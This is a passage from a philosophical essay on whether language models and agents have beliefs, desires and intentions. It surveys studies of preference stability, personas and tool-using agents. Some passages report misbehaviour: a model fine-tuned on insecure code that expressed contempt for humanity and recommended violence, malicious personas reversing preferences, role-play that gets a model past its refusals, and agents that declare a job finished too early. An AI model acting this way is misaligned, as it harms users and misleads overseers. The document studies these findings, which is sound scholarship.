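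They offer these links as assumptions we rely on every day, not as definitions. A teacher, for example, infers what a student knows from the student's answers. The links hold unless we have a particular reason for doubt, and it would be special pleading to accept them for people but not for chatbots without giving a reason.

The argument's starting point, "ChatGPT answered the question", is ambiguous. It may mean that ChatGPT produced a correct answer, or that it performed the speech act of answering. Frankish accepts that it produces answers but denies that it performs the act, so an argument that starts from the act assumes what he disputes. If the argument starts from the production of answers instead, the step to intentions is doubtful, because a pocket calculator produces the answer to 3 × 17 without intending anything. A chatbot's answers are far more varied than a calculator's, which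 is good evidence of belief*. But we infer people's goals from their answers because the relevant dispositions usually occur together in people, and a dispositionalist will want to check whether they also do in a chatbot.

Cappelen and Dever are more convincing about pleasure. Some philosophers hold that to want something is partly to be disposed to enjoy getting it, which would mean that anything incapable of enjoyment can't want things. Cappelen and Dever describe Josh, who wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in having run one. They also borrow a list of the marks of desire from Tim Schroeder, none of which is strictly necessary. Someone who wants a thing is typically disposed to do what they think will bring it about, to take pleasure in it, to think it good, to attend to reasons for it and to notice information that bears on it.

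This closely resembles one of Schwitzgebel's stereotypes. A chatbot may have several of these marks when a user's safety is at stake. It may pick out the word "bleach" from a long message about bathroom tiles, give reasons for keeping the bottles apart and suggest a safer cleaner. Pleasure is the mark it most obviously lacks, or at least the hardest to establish. On a narrow account, the chatbot could fit the stereotype closely enough to have a limited desire, but on a wide one, a lack of experiences would count against its having a desire, as it does with belief.

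### A bat in the window

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that a chatbot even performs a locutionary act. In one of their examples, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita said something false. If so, what she meant by "bat" depended on her intention, even though her listeners would have understood her differently. Intentions also settle what vaguer words mean. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true only if the speaker is comparing him with other children.

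They allow these intentions to be implicit, so it is enough that Sita's thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat". But they argue that a language model can't have even implicit intentions, partly because it represents "bat" with the same numbers whichever meaning is relevant. They also argue that it learned only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens and any implicit intention is to predict them.

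The point about numbers applies only to the first stage of processing. Later layers adjust the numbers to fit the preceding text, so "bat" gets different numbers after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. Learning to predict tokens can also produce internal states that track things other than tokens. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Using probes on the model's internal states, the researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

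Other philosophers reply that a model's words don't need intentions behind them, because they inherit their meanings from the people who wrote the training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. A speaker borrows a word's meaning only by intending to use it as others do. A dispositionalist can agree and still credit a model with that intention. If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, we can ask the model whether the bat might bite and how to get it out. If all the answers fit an animal, we have the same kind of evidence we would use to find out what Sita meant.

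### Intentions about other minds

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen says that Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn deny that models perform speech acts because they deny that models can form intentions. A dispositionalist can accept this if the reason is that models lack the dispositions of someone who intends something, but not if the reason is only that models are made of software. Tiehen notes that some dispositional accounts may allow models to have intentions, and avoids the dispute by arguing that models can't have intentions about *minds*. Assertion seems to require such intentions. On an analysis inspired by P. F. Strawson, when Nora asserts that it is raining, she intends her flatmate to believe it, and to believe it because he recognises this intention. She couldn't intend that without some grasp of what beliefs and intentions are.

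Tiehen holds that to understand what a belief is, you have to know what beliefs cause, and that language models can't learn about causes. The second claim relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that we can never tell from correlations alone what causes what. For example, in church records from Murcia, in Spain, between 1600 and 1836, rain on a given day was 71 per cent more likely if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer may bring rain, or drought may make people pray and, in that climate, also tend to be followed by rain. The records fit both hypotheses equally well, so we need an experiment or prior assumptions about causes to choose between them.

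But a model's training text contains much more than a table of prayers and rainfall does. It includes reports of experiments, warnings about this mistake, and many stories in which people do things because of what they believe. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn about causes from such text, as Tiehen acknowledges. The analysis of assertion may also be too strict. A three-year-old who would fail a false-belief test can still say that the dog is in the garden, and seems to be asserting it.

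Language models do fairly well on such tests. Tiehen thinks they use a different mechanism from ours and don't show some behaviour we should expect from anything that understood minds. The difference in mechanism alone wouldn't worry a dispositionalist, who would treat the model like Schwitzgebel's Jordan. But missing behaviour would count against the model, because someone who understands beliefs is prone to act on that understanding in all sorts of situations.

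### When the user stops typing

If Nora's flatmate didn't hear her warning about the gas, she would repeat it more loudly. If he poured the vinegar anyway, she would open the window and pull him out of the bathroom. If he had locked the door and gone quiet, she would bang on it. These dispositions make it true that she wants him to be safe and wasn't only saying something appropriate.

A chatbot shares some of these dispositions. If the user replies, "Just a splash?", it will probably repeat the warning and explain it another way. If he writes that he has already mixed them, it will probably tell him to leave the room and get some fresh air. It has several ways of promoting the same result and chooses among them according to what he tells it, which is much of what Stalnaker's definition of desire requires. But if he stops replying, it does nothing, because the software doesn't run the model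 again until another message arrives.

A defender could say that the silence only masks the chatbot's desire. If Nora were on the phone and the line went dead, she couldn't do anything either, but she would try to ring back, and when she reached him she would ask about the bleach first. We could test the chatbot by having the user return to the same conversation an hour later and ask for a pasta recipe. A chatbot that was only being cooperative would give him one. If it first asks whether he is all right, and does so reliably across many such emergencies, it has one more of the dispositions of someone who wanted to warn him.

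## Are a model's dispositions stable, and whose are they?

Suppose Nora writes to a chatbot, "A firm in Leeds has offered me a job. Should I take it?", and it advises her to accept. If she had written "Would it be sensible to take the job that a firm in Leeds has offered me?", it would have advised her to refuse. Both messages contain the same request and the same information. If the advice depends on the wording, we can't explain it by supposing that the chatbot wants her to take the job or that it wants her to turn it down.

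The instability objection starts from the idea that a desire or intention should lead to similar results in many situations. If small changes in wording change what a model seems to want, no lasting desire or intention explains its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. It is especially awkward for dispositionalists, who can say that something sometimes masks a desire, but not that a steady desire lies behind behaviour that is always erratic.

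Only some changes of wording test stability, though. If Nora writes "Talk me out of taking the job", she is making a different request, and if she mentions that her mother in Sheffield is ill, she is adding relevant evidence. A good friend would also respond differently to those messages. A fair test of stability must either keep the request and the evidence the same or compare what a model says it prefers with what it does.

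### Choosing a cause and working for it

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for stable preferences by having models choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single ranking could account for the choices. The method gives each outcome a number, its utility. In a simple version, the probability that a model picks outcome *i* over outcome *j* is Φ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in utility of 1 gives a probability of 84 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 98 per cent. So if a model picks saving elephants over saving otters 84 per cent of the time, and otters over toads equally often, it should pick elephants over toads 98 per cent of the time. If it usually picked toads over elephants, no set of utilities would fit its choices. The models' choices did fit a consistent ranking, and the fit improved as models became more capable.

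In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes included policies and numbers of lives saved within a religion, nationality or animal species. Rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the others, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and type of outcome.

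They then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which piece of work was better, without seeing the outcomes.

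Across 8,400 such pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is within the margin of error of 50 per cent. The models could do better. When the prompt ended by urging them to do their best because the competition was important, their work beat the ordinary version 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised its win rate to 61.2 per cent.

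By Stalnaker's definition, a model that wants the elephants saved, and believes that a better essay is more likely to win the money, should write a better essay. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But when Zhou and Ackerman attached a harmful cause to the prize, the models wrote worse than when the prompt mentioned no cause, winning only 40.5 per cent of the comparisons, excluding open refusals. So the promised consequences had some effect, though a model might also write worse simply because a prompt contains something it was trained to avoid.

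A conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another might still do equally good work whichever one receives her fee. Zhou and Ackerman tested no human writers, so we don't know how large a difference to expect. They also didn't test the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, their results make it hard to treat a consistent ranking as a set of full desires. The models had a stable disposition to choose one outcome over another, which is only one of the many dispositions that normally go with wanting it. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. The preferences seem to affect mainly decisions that resemble the original choices.

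### Words and deeds

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared what models say about their values with the actions they choose across a range of cultural and social situations. The rate of agreement was mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the best result was 0.653, for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are now very old. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also reports a mismatch between models' descriptions of themselves and their behaviour.

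*Alignment Revisited* (2025) set out to measure the difference between stated and revealed preferences in versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, but had to leave Claude out of that analysis because it stayed neutral when asked directly. Staying neutral can also be a stable disposition, but it leaves researchers without a stated preference to compare with the model's later choices.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports the most favourable results. Its first experiment compared the preferences that models stated with the choices they then made as they moved around a virtual environment, and the two were robustly correlated. In the second, changing the prompts generally changed the models' responses, though not simply at random. So a model's stated preferences can match its choices even when both depend on the prompt.

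People also say one thing and do another. Someone who values fitness may still take the lift. We usually look for something that interferes, such as laziness or temptation, and for other situations in which the professed value does affect what they do, rather than conclude that they have no values. A low score on a consistency test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no values, unless we know how people score on the same test and whether the model's lapses follow a pattern.

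Some of GPT-4o's changes of attitude followed a human pattern. People tend to adjust their attitudes to fit what someone has induced them to do, as Festinger and Carlsmith's participants did after being paid a dollar to lie, and they adjust them more if they feel they had a choice. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against something and then checked whether its stated view had changed. Its view shifted toward the essay, and shifted more when the instructions had appeared to let it choose a side. Some shift is easy to explain, because the essay was still part of the text the model was continuing. The effect of an apparent choice is more surprising, although a model could have learned it from the many descriptions of people standing by their decisions.

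Festinger and Carlsmith's participants kept their new opinions after they left the experiment. If a user closes the conversation with GPT-4o and starts another, the new conversation doesn't include the essay, so its effect is lost unless the product keeps a memory. Whether the original change counts as a change of mind depends on what we think held the opinion.

### Ten users, ten aims

A trained model's weights don't change, so its dispositions are in one sense perfectly stable. The instability objection is about whether these dispositions, taken as a group, belong to something with aims, and the answer may depend on which ones we include in the group.

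Suppose ten people with different aims are using the same model. One wants to win a game of chess, and another wants to lose one to a child without the child noticing. A third wants a speech in favour of a bypass, and a fourth wants a speech against it. The model serves each user's aim. The table lists the main candidates for what has the aims, and the verdict each suggests.

| What has the aims? | What it is | Verdict on the ten conversations |
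|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The function that the weights define | One incoherent agent, or one with a standing aim to help |
| Physical instance | A particular machine running the model | Fragments of many conversations with unrelated aims |
| Virtual instance | The model running in one conversation, on whatever machines | Ten brief, coherent agents |
| Thread | The chain of copies that carry on one conversation, even if the model changes | Ten brief agents that can survive a change of model |
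| Character | A stable personality that the model can take on | One helpful assistant appearing ten times |

To compare the first and third candidates, suppose that each of the ten conversations contains 20 choices, and that the model serves its user's aim in 19 of them. If we ascribe a desire for the bypass to the whole model, we predict 19 of the 20 choices in the conversation where the user wants the bypass. In the other nine, that desire doesn't help us predict, so we might get half the choices right by guessing. That makes 19 + 9 × 10 = 109 out of 200, or about 55 per cent. If we give each conversation its own aim, we get 190 right. But we also get 190 right if we give the whole model a single aim, to help whoever is typing, and look at what each user asked for.

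We could account for every reply by treating each one as the work of a different agent that wanted to do exactly what it did, but this would explain no more than saying that a lectern stays put because it wants to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that avoids this problem. Goldstein and Lederman look for things whose behaviour we can predict with fairly simple, coherent sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing a system too finely. They think a whole model doesn't qualify because its behaviour varies too much, but a model in a single conversation does, because it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless and takes on further goals from the prompt.

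Halfway through, the user who wanted the speech for the bypass writes, "Actually, I've changed my mind. Make it a speech against." If the chatbot had come to want the bypass, it would object, or at least try to talk her round. Normally it will just write the new speech, which is evidence for a standing desire to help rather than a temporary desire for the bypass. Attributing the standing desire also lets us predict what the chatbot will do in an eleventh conversation, which is another reason to favour it. The chatbot is like a speechwriter who works for any paying client and may have no opinion about bypasses.

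In other cases the conversation seems to produce a preference. Suppose a user asks a model to name its favourite drink, and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4. The chance that ten separate conversations all get the same answer is 0.6^10 + 0.4^10, or about 0.6 per cent. But once "coffee" is part of a conversation, the model may go on to defend coffee consistently, choose a café over a tea room in a story about itself and decline an imaginary cup of Darjeeling. The trained model has at most a slight leaning toward tea, while this conversation has most of the verbal dispositions of a coffee drinker. Whether "the model" prefers tea or coffee therefore depends on whether we mean the trained model or the conversation.

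### Quasi-agents and threads

Some people who talk to a chatbot for months come to believe that a new being has emerged from their conversations. David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from such people, and he calls the being they describe "Aura". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he asks what these people have been talking to.

Chalmers first sets aside the question of whether models really believe anything. He defines a *quasi-belief* that *p* as a state had by anything that is "behaviorally interpretable as believing that p", under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, and he defines *quasi-desire* in the same way. An interpretationist would define belief itself like this, but Chalmers is only stipulating the meaning of a new term, and he leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. A *quasi-agent* is, roughly, something we can interpret as an agent with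 such states. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful reply, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, we should expect it to give that solution, other things being equal.

Chalmers admits that these states are "cheap". A Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, has a quasi-desire to travel across the flat and, if it has a map, a quasi-belief about the flat's shape. Schwitzgebel's belief* requires more. The Roomba has few of the dispositions of someone who believes that the kitchen is next to the hall. For example, it can't tell a guest the way or work out that a burning smell in the hall may come from the kitchen.

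He also replies to the instability objection. Interpretation needs only "a core of consistency", he argues, so a model can have many quasi-beliefs even if it is too inconsistent to have any on some subjects. That seems right, since Geraldine is inconsistent about her son's marijuana but has plenty of settled beliefs about what he likes for dinner. But a model's consistent core may not include a particular value or aim, so we still have to test for each one.

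Chalmers sets five conditions for deciding what has the quasi-beliefs. The thing we talk to should process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, and be coherent in what it seems to believe and want. It should also have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system. The trained model meets these conditions poorly because it is an abstract function that doesn't change as a conversation proceeds, and because its behaviour varies so much between conversations. A particular machine does no better, because a data centre in New York may handle one message and a data centre in Texas the next, while each machine also works on other people's conversations.

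The virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, is a better candidate. But some products switch between a quick model and a slower reasoning model during a conversation, so the user would be talking to two things. Chalmers therefore prefers *threads*. After one copy of a model handles a message, the system may pass the conversation history, including that message and the reply, to another copy as its context. The second copy is then the *successor* of the first. If the same copy receives the history again, it is its own successor. A thread is a series of copies, each considered only while it handles a single step of the conversation, and each the successor of the one before. The successor relation works roughly like memory, since each copy starts with a record of what the earlier ones said.

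Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that threads are so unified. Two companies' models could take turns writing the tokens of a reply, and Congdon expects that the reply would still make sense. If so, what looks like one speaker might be only a text that both models can continue.

A dispositionalist also worries that a thread's dispositions can change mid-conversation. Suppose a product switches from a model that admits when it doesn't know something to one that usually guesses. The thread continues with the same record of the conversation, but the user can no longer trust it in the same way. People change too, but rarely between one sentence and the next. Threads seem the right unit for questions about what someone said or promised earlier, but we also need to know which model is running to answer questions about what the thing would say or do if the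 conversation went differently.

### From one word to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that no mind lasts through even a single thread. Each run of a model produces one token, and in his view successive runs share only the transcript and similar weights, which is far too little for a mind to last from one run to the next. He calls the appearance of a single character throughout the thread a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* praises his paper but disputes this claim.

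Beckmann and Butlin reply that successive runs share more than the transcript. For each token, the model computes and stores numbers that later runs can use, so information about earlier words reaches later runs without appearing in the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, the run for the 101st token has 64,000 such links to earlier runs (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers.

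Some of what passes along these links resembles an intention. When researchers asked a version of Claude to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." An internal feature that stood for "rabbit" was active before the model started the line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Like Nora's plan to catch the 7:00, the feature came before the action and guided the steps toward it, though it only had to last for a few words.

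Birch could answer that the stored numbers all come from the transcript and the weights. When a conversation moves to another machine, the system usually rebuilds them by running the model over the transcript again. But if the conversation moves after the words "His hunger", the same model will rebuild much the same plan, even though the transcript doesn't mention a rabbit. A different model might plan another ending, such as "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model brings a new mind, if there are any minds here, and they prefer virtual instances to threads for this reason.

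Their argument matters most to representationalists, who care whether an internal state persists. A dispositionalist can describe the case more simply. After "His hunger", one model is disposed to end the line with "rabbit", and this holds wherever the model runs. That disposition is a real but very short-lived stance toward action. It belongs to the model together with the conversation so far, because the trained model alone has no tendency to write about rabbits until a prompt mentions something like a carrot.

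### Actors and characters

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the model is more like an actor with an unlimited repertoire than like any of the characters. It can play a physician in one conversation and a Shakespearean villain in the next. If the villain says he wants to poison the king, it doesn't follow that the model or anyone else wants the king dead. Shanahan later suggested, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with the context.

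An actor playing Lady Macbeth has beliefs and desires of her own, and if the scenery caught fire, she would drop the role and run. We can look for something similar in a chatbot that is playing a villain by having the user interrupt to say that his child is choking. If the chatbot drops the role and explains what to do, its tendency to help belongs to something more stable than the villain.

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish passing roles like this from *personas*, which they define as profiles that are stable, recognisable across conversations, and broadly coherent in their beliefs, values and traits. The helpful assistant is the clearest example, because developers train models to return to it. They also cite evidence that the difference between a role and a persona affects behaviour. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, still refuses harmful requests, but a model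 that researchers have pushed more deeply into the part does not. In another study, models that convincingly played historical figures mostly kept their usual internal distinction between true and false statements.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a second persona by accident when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to express contempt for humanity and recommend violence in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Training on secure code had no such effect. Other researchers traced such changes to particular directions in a model's internal numbers. Adding to the numbers along one of these directions made a model malicious, and subtracting from them restored its normal behavior. The model probably already had the dispositions of a malicious character, and the training made them easier to trigger rather than teaching it a whole range of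 new opinions.

A model's preferences can reverse when its persona changes. Oscar Gilg and colleagues found a pattern inside a model that tracked how much it favoured a task. With the usual assistant persona, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but with a malicious persona it was strong for the fraudulent email. Someone who tested the model without noticing the change of persona would conclude that its preferences were unstable, although each persona's preferences may be quite consistent.

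It is less certain how sharply these characters are separated. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models with public weights play 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and averaged each model's internal numbers for each role. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, though another needed 19. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like the ordinary assistant to more fantastical ones. During a conversation that led a model to describe itself as conscious, as Aura does, the model moved steadily along this dimension, away from the assistant's end. When the researchers limited this movement, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

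Beckmann and Butlin then tested how such a character persists from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which a model had turned into Aura and shifted the numbers the model had stored for its own earlier replies about 15 per cent toward the assistant, without changing the words. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the change and a language model all ten times after it. This small, preliminary experiment on one model suggests that Aura doesn't depend only on the visible text.

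If it is personas that have beliefs and desires, we still have to decide how to count them. On one view, each conversation has its own persona, and a new mind appears if the assistant turns into Aura partway through. A similar question arises about Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an accident drove an iron rod through his brain. His friends said that he was "no longer Gage", but most people think he was the same man. He kept his memories, and Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant said.

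On the other view, every conversation with Aura on the same model involves the same Aura. Someone who lost their account and brought the character back in a new conversation might well feel that they had found an old friend. But if two users told her incompatible things about the news, she would believe both things at once, in conversations that couldn't affect each other. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison helps make sense of the contradiction, but a person can usually remember having thought otherwise, whereas Aura has no access in either conversation to the other.

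A model's dispositions may not all have the same owner. The tendency to say that Paris is the capital of France belongs to the trained model and appears in nearly all its conversations. The tendency to call Orrin the capital of Veldania belongs only to a conversation in which someone has said so. A habit of refusing to help with fraud may belong to the assistant persona. But an agent acts on its beliefs and desires together, so whatever we count as the agent must have both. When a chatbot deliberately loses a chess game to please a child, it uses what the model learned about chess in training and an aim that a user supplied in the conversation. The smallest thing that has both is the model running in that conversation. If we treat that as the agent, different aims in different conversations are no more incoherent than different aims in different people.

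This answer doesn't remove the instability we began with. Nora's two messages would have started two different conversations, so we could say that one involved a short-lived agent that favoured Leeds and the other involved one that favoured Sheffield. But if every change of wording creates a new agent, we can excuse any inconsistency. Even a short-lived desire has to survive some changes. If the agent that favoured Leeds would switch to Sheffield as soon as Nora rephrased a later question, treating each conversation as a separate agent wouldn't support the claim that it wanted her to take the job.

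### Does "quasi-" postpone the question?

Congdon's main objection to quasi-beliefs is that they let philosophers put off deciding whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, which he thinks they must eventually do. By Chalmers's definition, even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could have had a quasi-desire to learn more about its users, but Congdon thinks current models differ from ELIZA in kind. He also points out that a user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once by telling it to act as a villain. In his view, something so easy to reverse is a prediction about what fits the context rather than a psychological state.

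The research on roles and personas weakens the point about villains. A model that plays a villain on request has changed what it says, but it may still refuse to help with a real crime and answer correctly once the role-play ends. A careful interpreter will attribute the villain's opinions to the character, not the model. If the change goes deeper, as it did after the training on insecure code, the model's quasi-beliefs or quasi-desires have changed, as a person's can. A model can have these states even if they are easy to change.

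The complaint about postponement is partly correct, since Chalmers says his definition doesn't settle whether models have beliefs. But he has a good reason to leave that question open for now. In the announcement of a lecture at Caltech, he argues that quasi-agency is enough to raise many important issues even if models aren't conscious beings with full concepts and rationality. For example, if a chatbot quasi-desires to keep a customer talking, the customer will want to know that, whichever theory of desire is correct.

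The remaining questions also depend on the theory. An interpretationist has nothing left to settle, while a representationalist still has to look inside the model and someone with Schwitzgebel's wide account has to ask about experience. A dispositionalist who leaves experience out has to find out how much of the usual dispositional profile accompanies each quasi-belief. That would distinguish ELIZA from a current model by degree. For example, ELIZA could ask a user to say more about his mother, but it couldn't have used anything he said to advise him about her birthday.

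An hour after his accident with the bleach, Nora's flatmate may open a new conversation to ask for his pasta recipe. The chatbot will probably give him one without asking how he is. On Chalmers's view, he is now talking to a different quasi-agent, which has no information about the accident. Its failure to ask is no evidence about what the earlier quasi-agent wanted, but the earlier one can't do anything more for him unless he returns to that conversation.

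## What changes when a model's words operate tools?

The chatbot that warned Nora's flatmate about chlorine gas could do nothing once he stopped replying. If someone connected the same model to a telephone and the bathroom's extractor fan, it could turn on the fan and call for help. The model would still only produce text, but other software would execute some of it. Engineers call text of this kind a *tool call*, and they call a model that works through many tool calls an agent. That doesn't settle whether the model is an agent in the philosophers' sense, a system that acts for reasons.

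### How the loop works

Suppose Nora's firm has a program that emails people half an hour before each meeting. Since the clocks went forward in March, the reminders have arrived an hour late, and she asks a coding agent to fix this. The work then goes round a loop:

1. A surrounding program gives the model a text with Nora's request and a list of tools, such as searching files, editing them and running tests.
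2. The model writes a command, for example to search the firm's code for the word "reminder".
3. The program recognises the command, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
4. The model continues from the longer text. It now has the name of the right file, so it writes a command to open it.
5. The loop repeats until the model writes a message to Nora that contains no command.

The model is still the same function from texts to probabilities, but the world outside the conversation now supplies part of its input. If an edit breaks something, a report of failed tests appears in the text and the model continues from there. These loops can be very long. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built browser games starting from an empty folder. A run took about 1,000 calls to the model on average, and the longest took 14,407.

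### Is writing a command an action?

A disposition to write a command isn't always a disposition to act. A model might write "delete the old reminders" in a manual or a short story, and if nobody has connected any tools, nothing happens. But human actions depend on outside connections too. Nora can light the hall by pressing a switch only because an electrician wired it. On Davidson's view, pressing the switch and lighting the hall are one action under two descriptions. Writing the command and deleting the reminders could be one action in the same way.

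It matters more whether the model writes the command because of what the command does. Suppose we secretly disconnect the tool that saves files, so that every edit returns an error. A model that merely wrote the kind of text programmers write might still announce that the reminders now work. A model that wrote the command in order to change the file should try another way of saving it, or tell Nora that it can't.

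Tools also let us compare a model's words with its actions. Ryle's skater called the ice safe but stayed at the edge, and we had no such check on a model that could only talk. If a coding agent tells Nora that the fault is in the calendar file but spends its next ten commands on the email file, we have some reason to doubt its report. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looked for such mismatches in agents moving around simple mazes described in text. It estimated what an agent believed from its reports and internal states, and compared this with its moves. Some failures seemed to occur because the agent used the information it had poorly, not because it lacked information. When the researchers transplanted the reasoning from one decision into another, the agent's move followed the transplanted reasoning, so the written reasoning influenced what the agent did.

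### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems of this kind have beliefs and desires according to almost every theory. They discuss *language agents*, which consist of a language model inside a program that stores observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Its 25 inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model.

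Each inhabitant began with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. The program recorded the inhabitant's observations in a file called the memory stream, and used the model to rate each memory's importance and find the ones relevant to the moment. From time to time it prompted the model to draw more general conclusions about the inhabitant's life. Each day the model wrote a plan, which it could revise as things happened. One inhabitant's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That inhabitant invited others around town, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into the plan.

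By Stalnaker's definition, this inhabitant wanted a party, since its plans and conversations tended to bring one about. An interpretationist can add that little besides the party connects the many conversations it had that day. Representationalists usually require more, but the inhabitant's memory stream contains English sentences that can be true or false and that affect what it does. The exceptions Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list are theories that require experiences or enjoyment, and theories that define belief by how human minds work, which may exclude anything built so differently.

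A dispositionalist can accept that the inhabitant wanted a party without identifying the desire with a stored sentence. On this view, the desire consisted in what the inhabitant was prone to do, and the sentence was one cause of that. A sentence in Nora's diary isn't one of her beliefs if she never reads the diary, and a line in the memory stream has no effect unless the program retrieves it and the model uses it. Much of what an inhabitant has to believe to plan a party, such as that guests need to know the date, may come from the model's training and not be in the file.

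We also know less about these dispositions than the story suggests. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the researchers tested the contributions of memory, reflection and planning by removing them and seeing how believable the inhabitants then appeared. An inhabitant could appear believable even if its dispositions were not robust. It would be more informative to close the café where an inhabitant planned to hold the party and see whether it changed its plans.

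### Who wants the party, the model or the program?

In Smallville, the goal of holding a party is stored in a file, while most of the knowledge about parties is in the model. Only the whole system, including the model, the files and the program that links them, has both.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, think that language agents are too poorly defined to count as normal agents. The model keeps no record from one run to the next, a small change of wording can alter what it does, and everything that lasts is in the software around it. An observer may therefore be unable to say where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, or whether two runs involve the same agent. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. The comparison also suggests a reply to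 Perrier and Bennett. The hero plainly has intentions of his own, although they are less secure than other people's because anyone who altered his notes could change them.

Experiments can show what the model and the program around it each contribute. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct, valid items and continue until an outside check confirmed the total. The agents could make plausible individual tool calls and still submit duplicates or declare the job finished too early. With an added program that tracked what they had already found, they succeeded 69 to 78 per cent of the time and submitted no duplicates. On another kind of task, a program that tracked the remaining work led to success rates of 25 to 50 per cent in settings where agents with more ordinary programs completed nothing. In these cases the model could do much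 of the work but needed the program to keep going. Persistence is one of the main differences between an intention and a passing desire, so if these systems intend to finish the job, the intention belongs to the model and the program together.

### The second drawer on the left

Tools can include wheels and arms. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone has since moved them. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to the old drawer, and we can explain its route by saying it believes* the pills are still there. If it is sophisticated enough, it will also tell people they are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it will at least not hold out an empty hand to the patient. It will ask whether someone has moved the pills, and then search or call for help.

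A text-only model could also be wrong about the drawer, but it would have no movements to compare with its answer. The robot's speech, movements and response to the empty drawer all fit a single false belief*, much as Nora's words and actions fit her belief about the mouse. The robot can also check its beliefs* by looking, an ability Shanahan found missing in a simple chatbot. Schwitzgebel would call this robot a clear case of belief*, but only an in-between case of belief if it has no experiences. He expects people will soon find the distinction hard to maintain and simply say that such robots believe things.

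### What agents can do in 2026

Most agents work on computers rather than in hospitals, and some of their tasks now take hours. Bai and colleagues asked agents to build games, which typically took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model. The agents had to find or generate their own 3D objects.

OpenAI uses coding agents in its own research. The company says the agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). By mid-August, its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

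Agents do a great deal of useful work, but success alone doesn't show that they intend to do it. A dishwasher reliably cleans plates without intending anything. Failure doesn't rule out intention either, since a novice at darts can miss the target they're aiming at. We also need to know whether a system uses the abilities it has, and what it would do if circumstances were different.

### Measuring effort

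Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score the model's abilities allow − random score)

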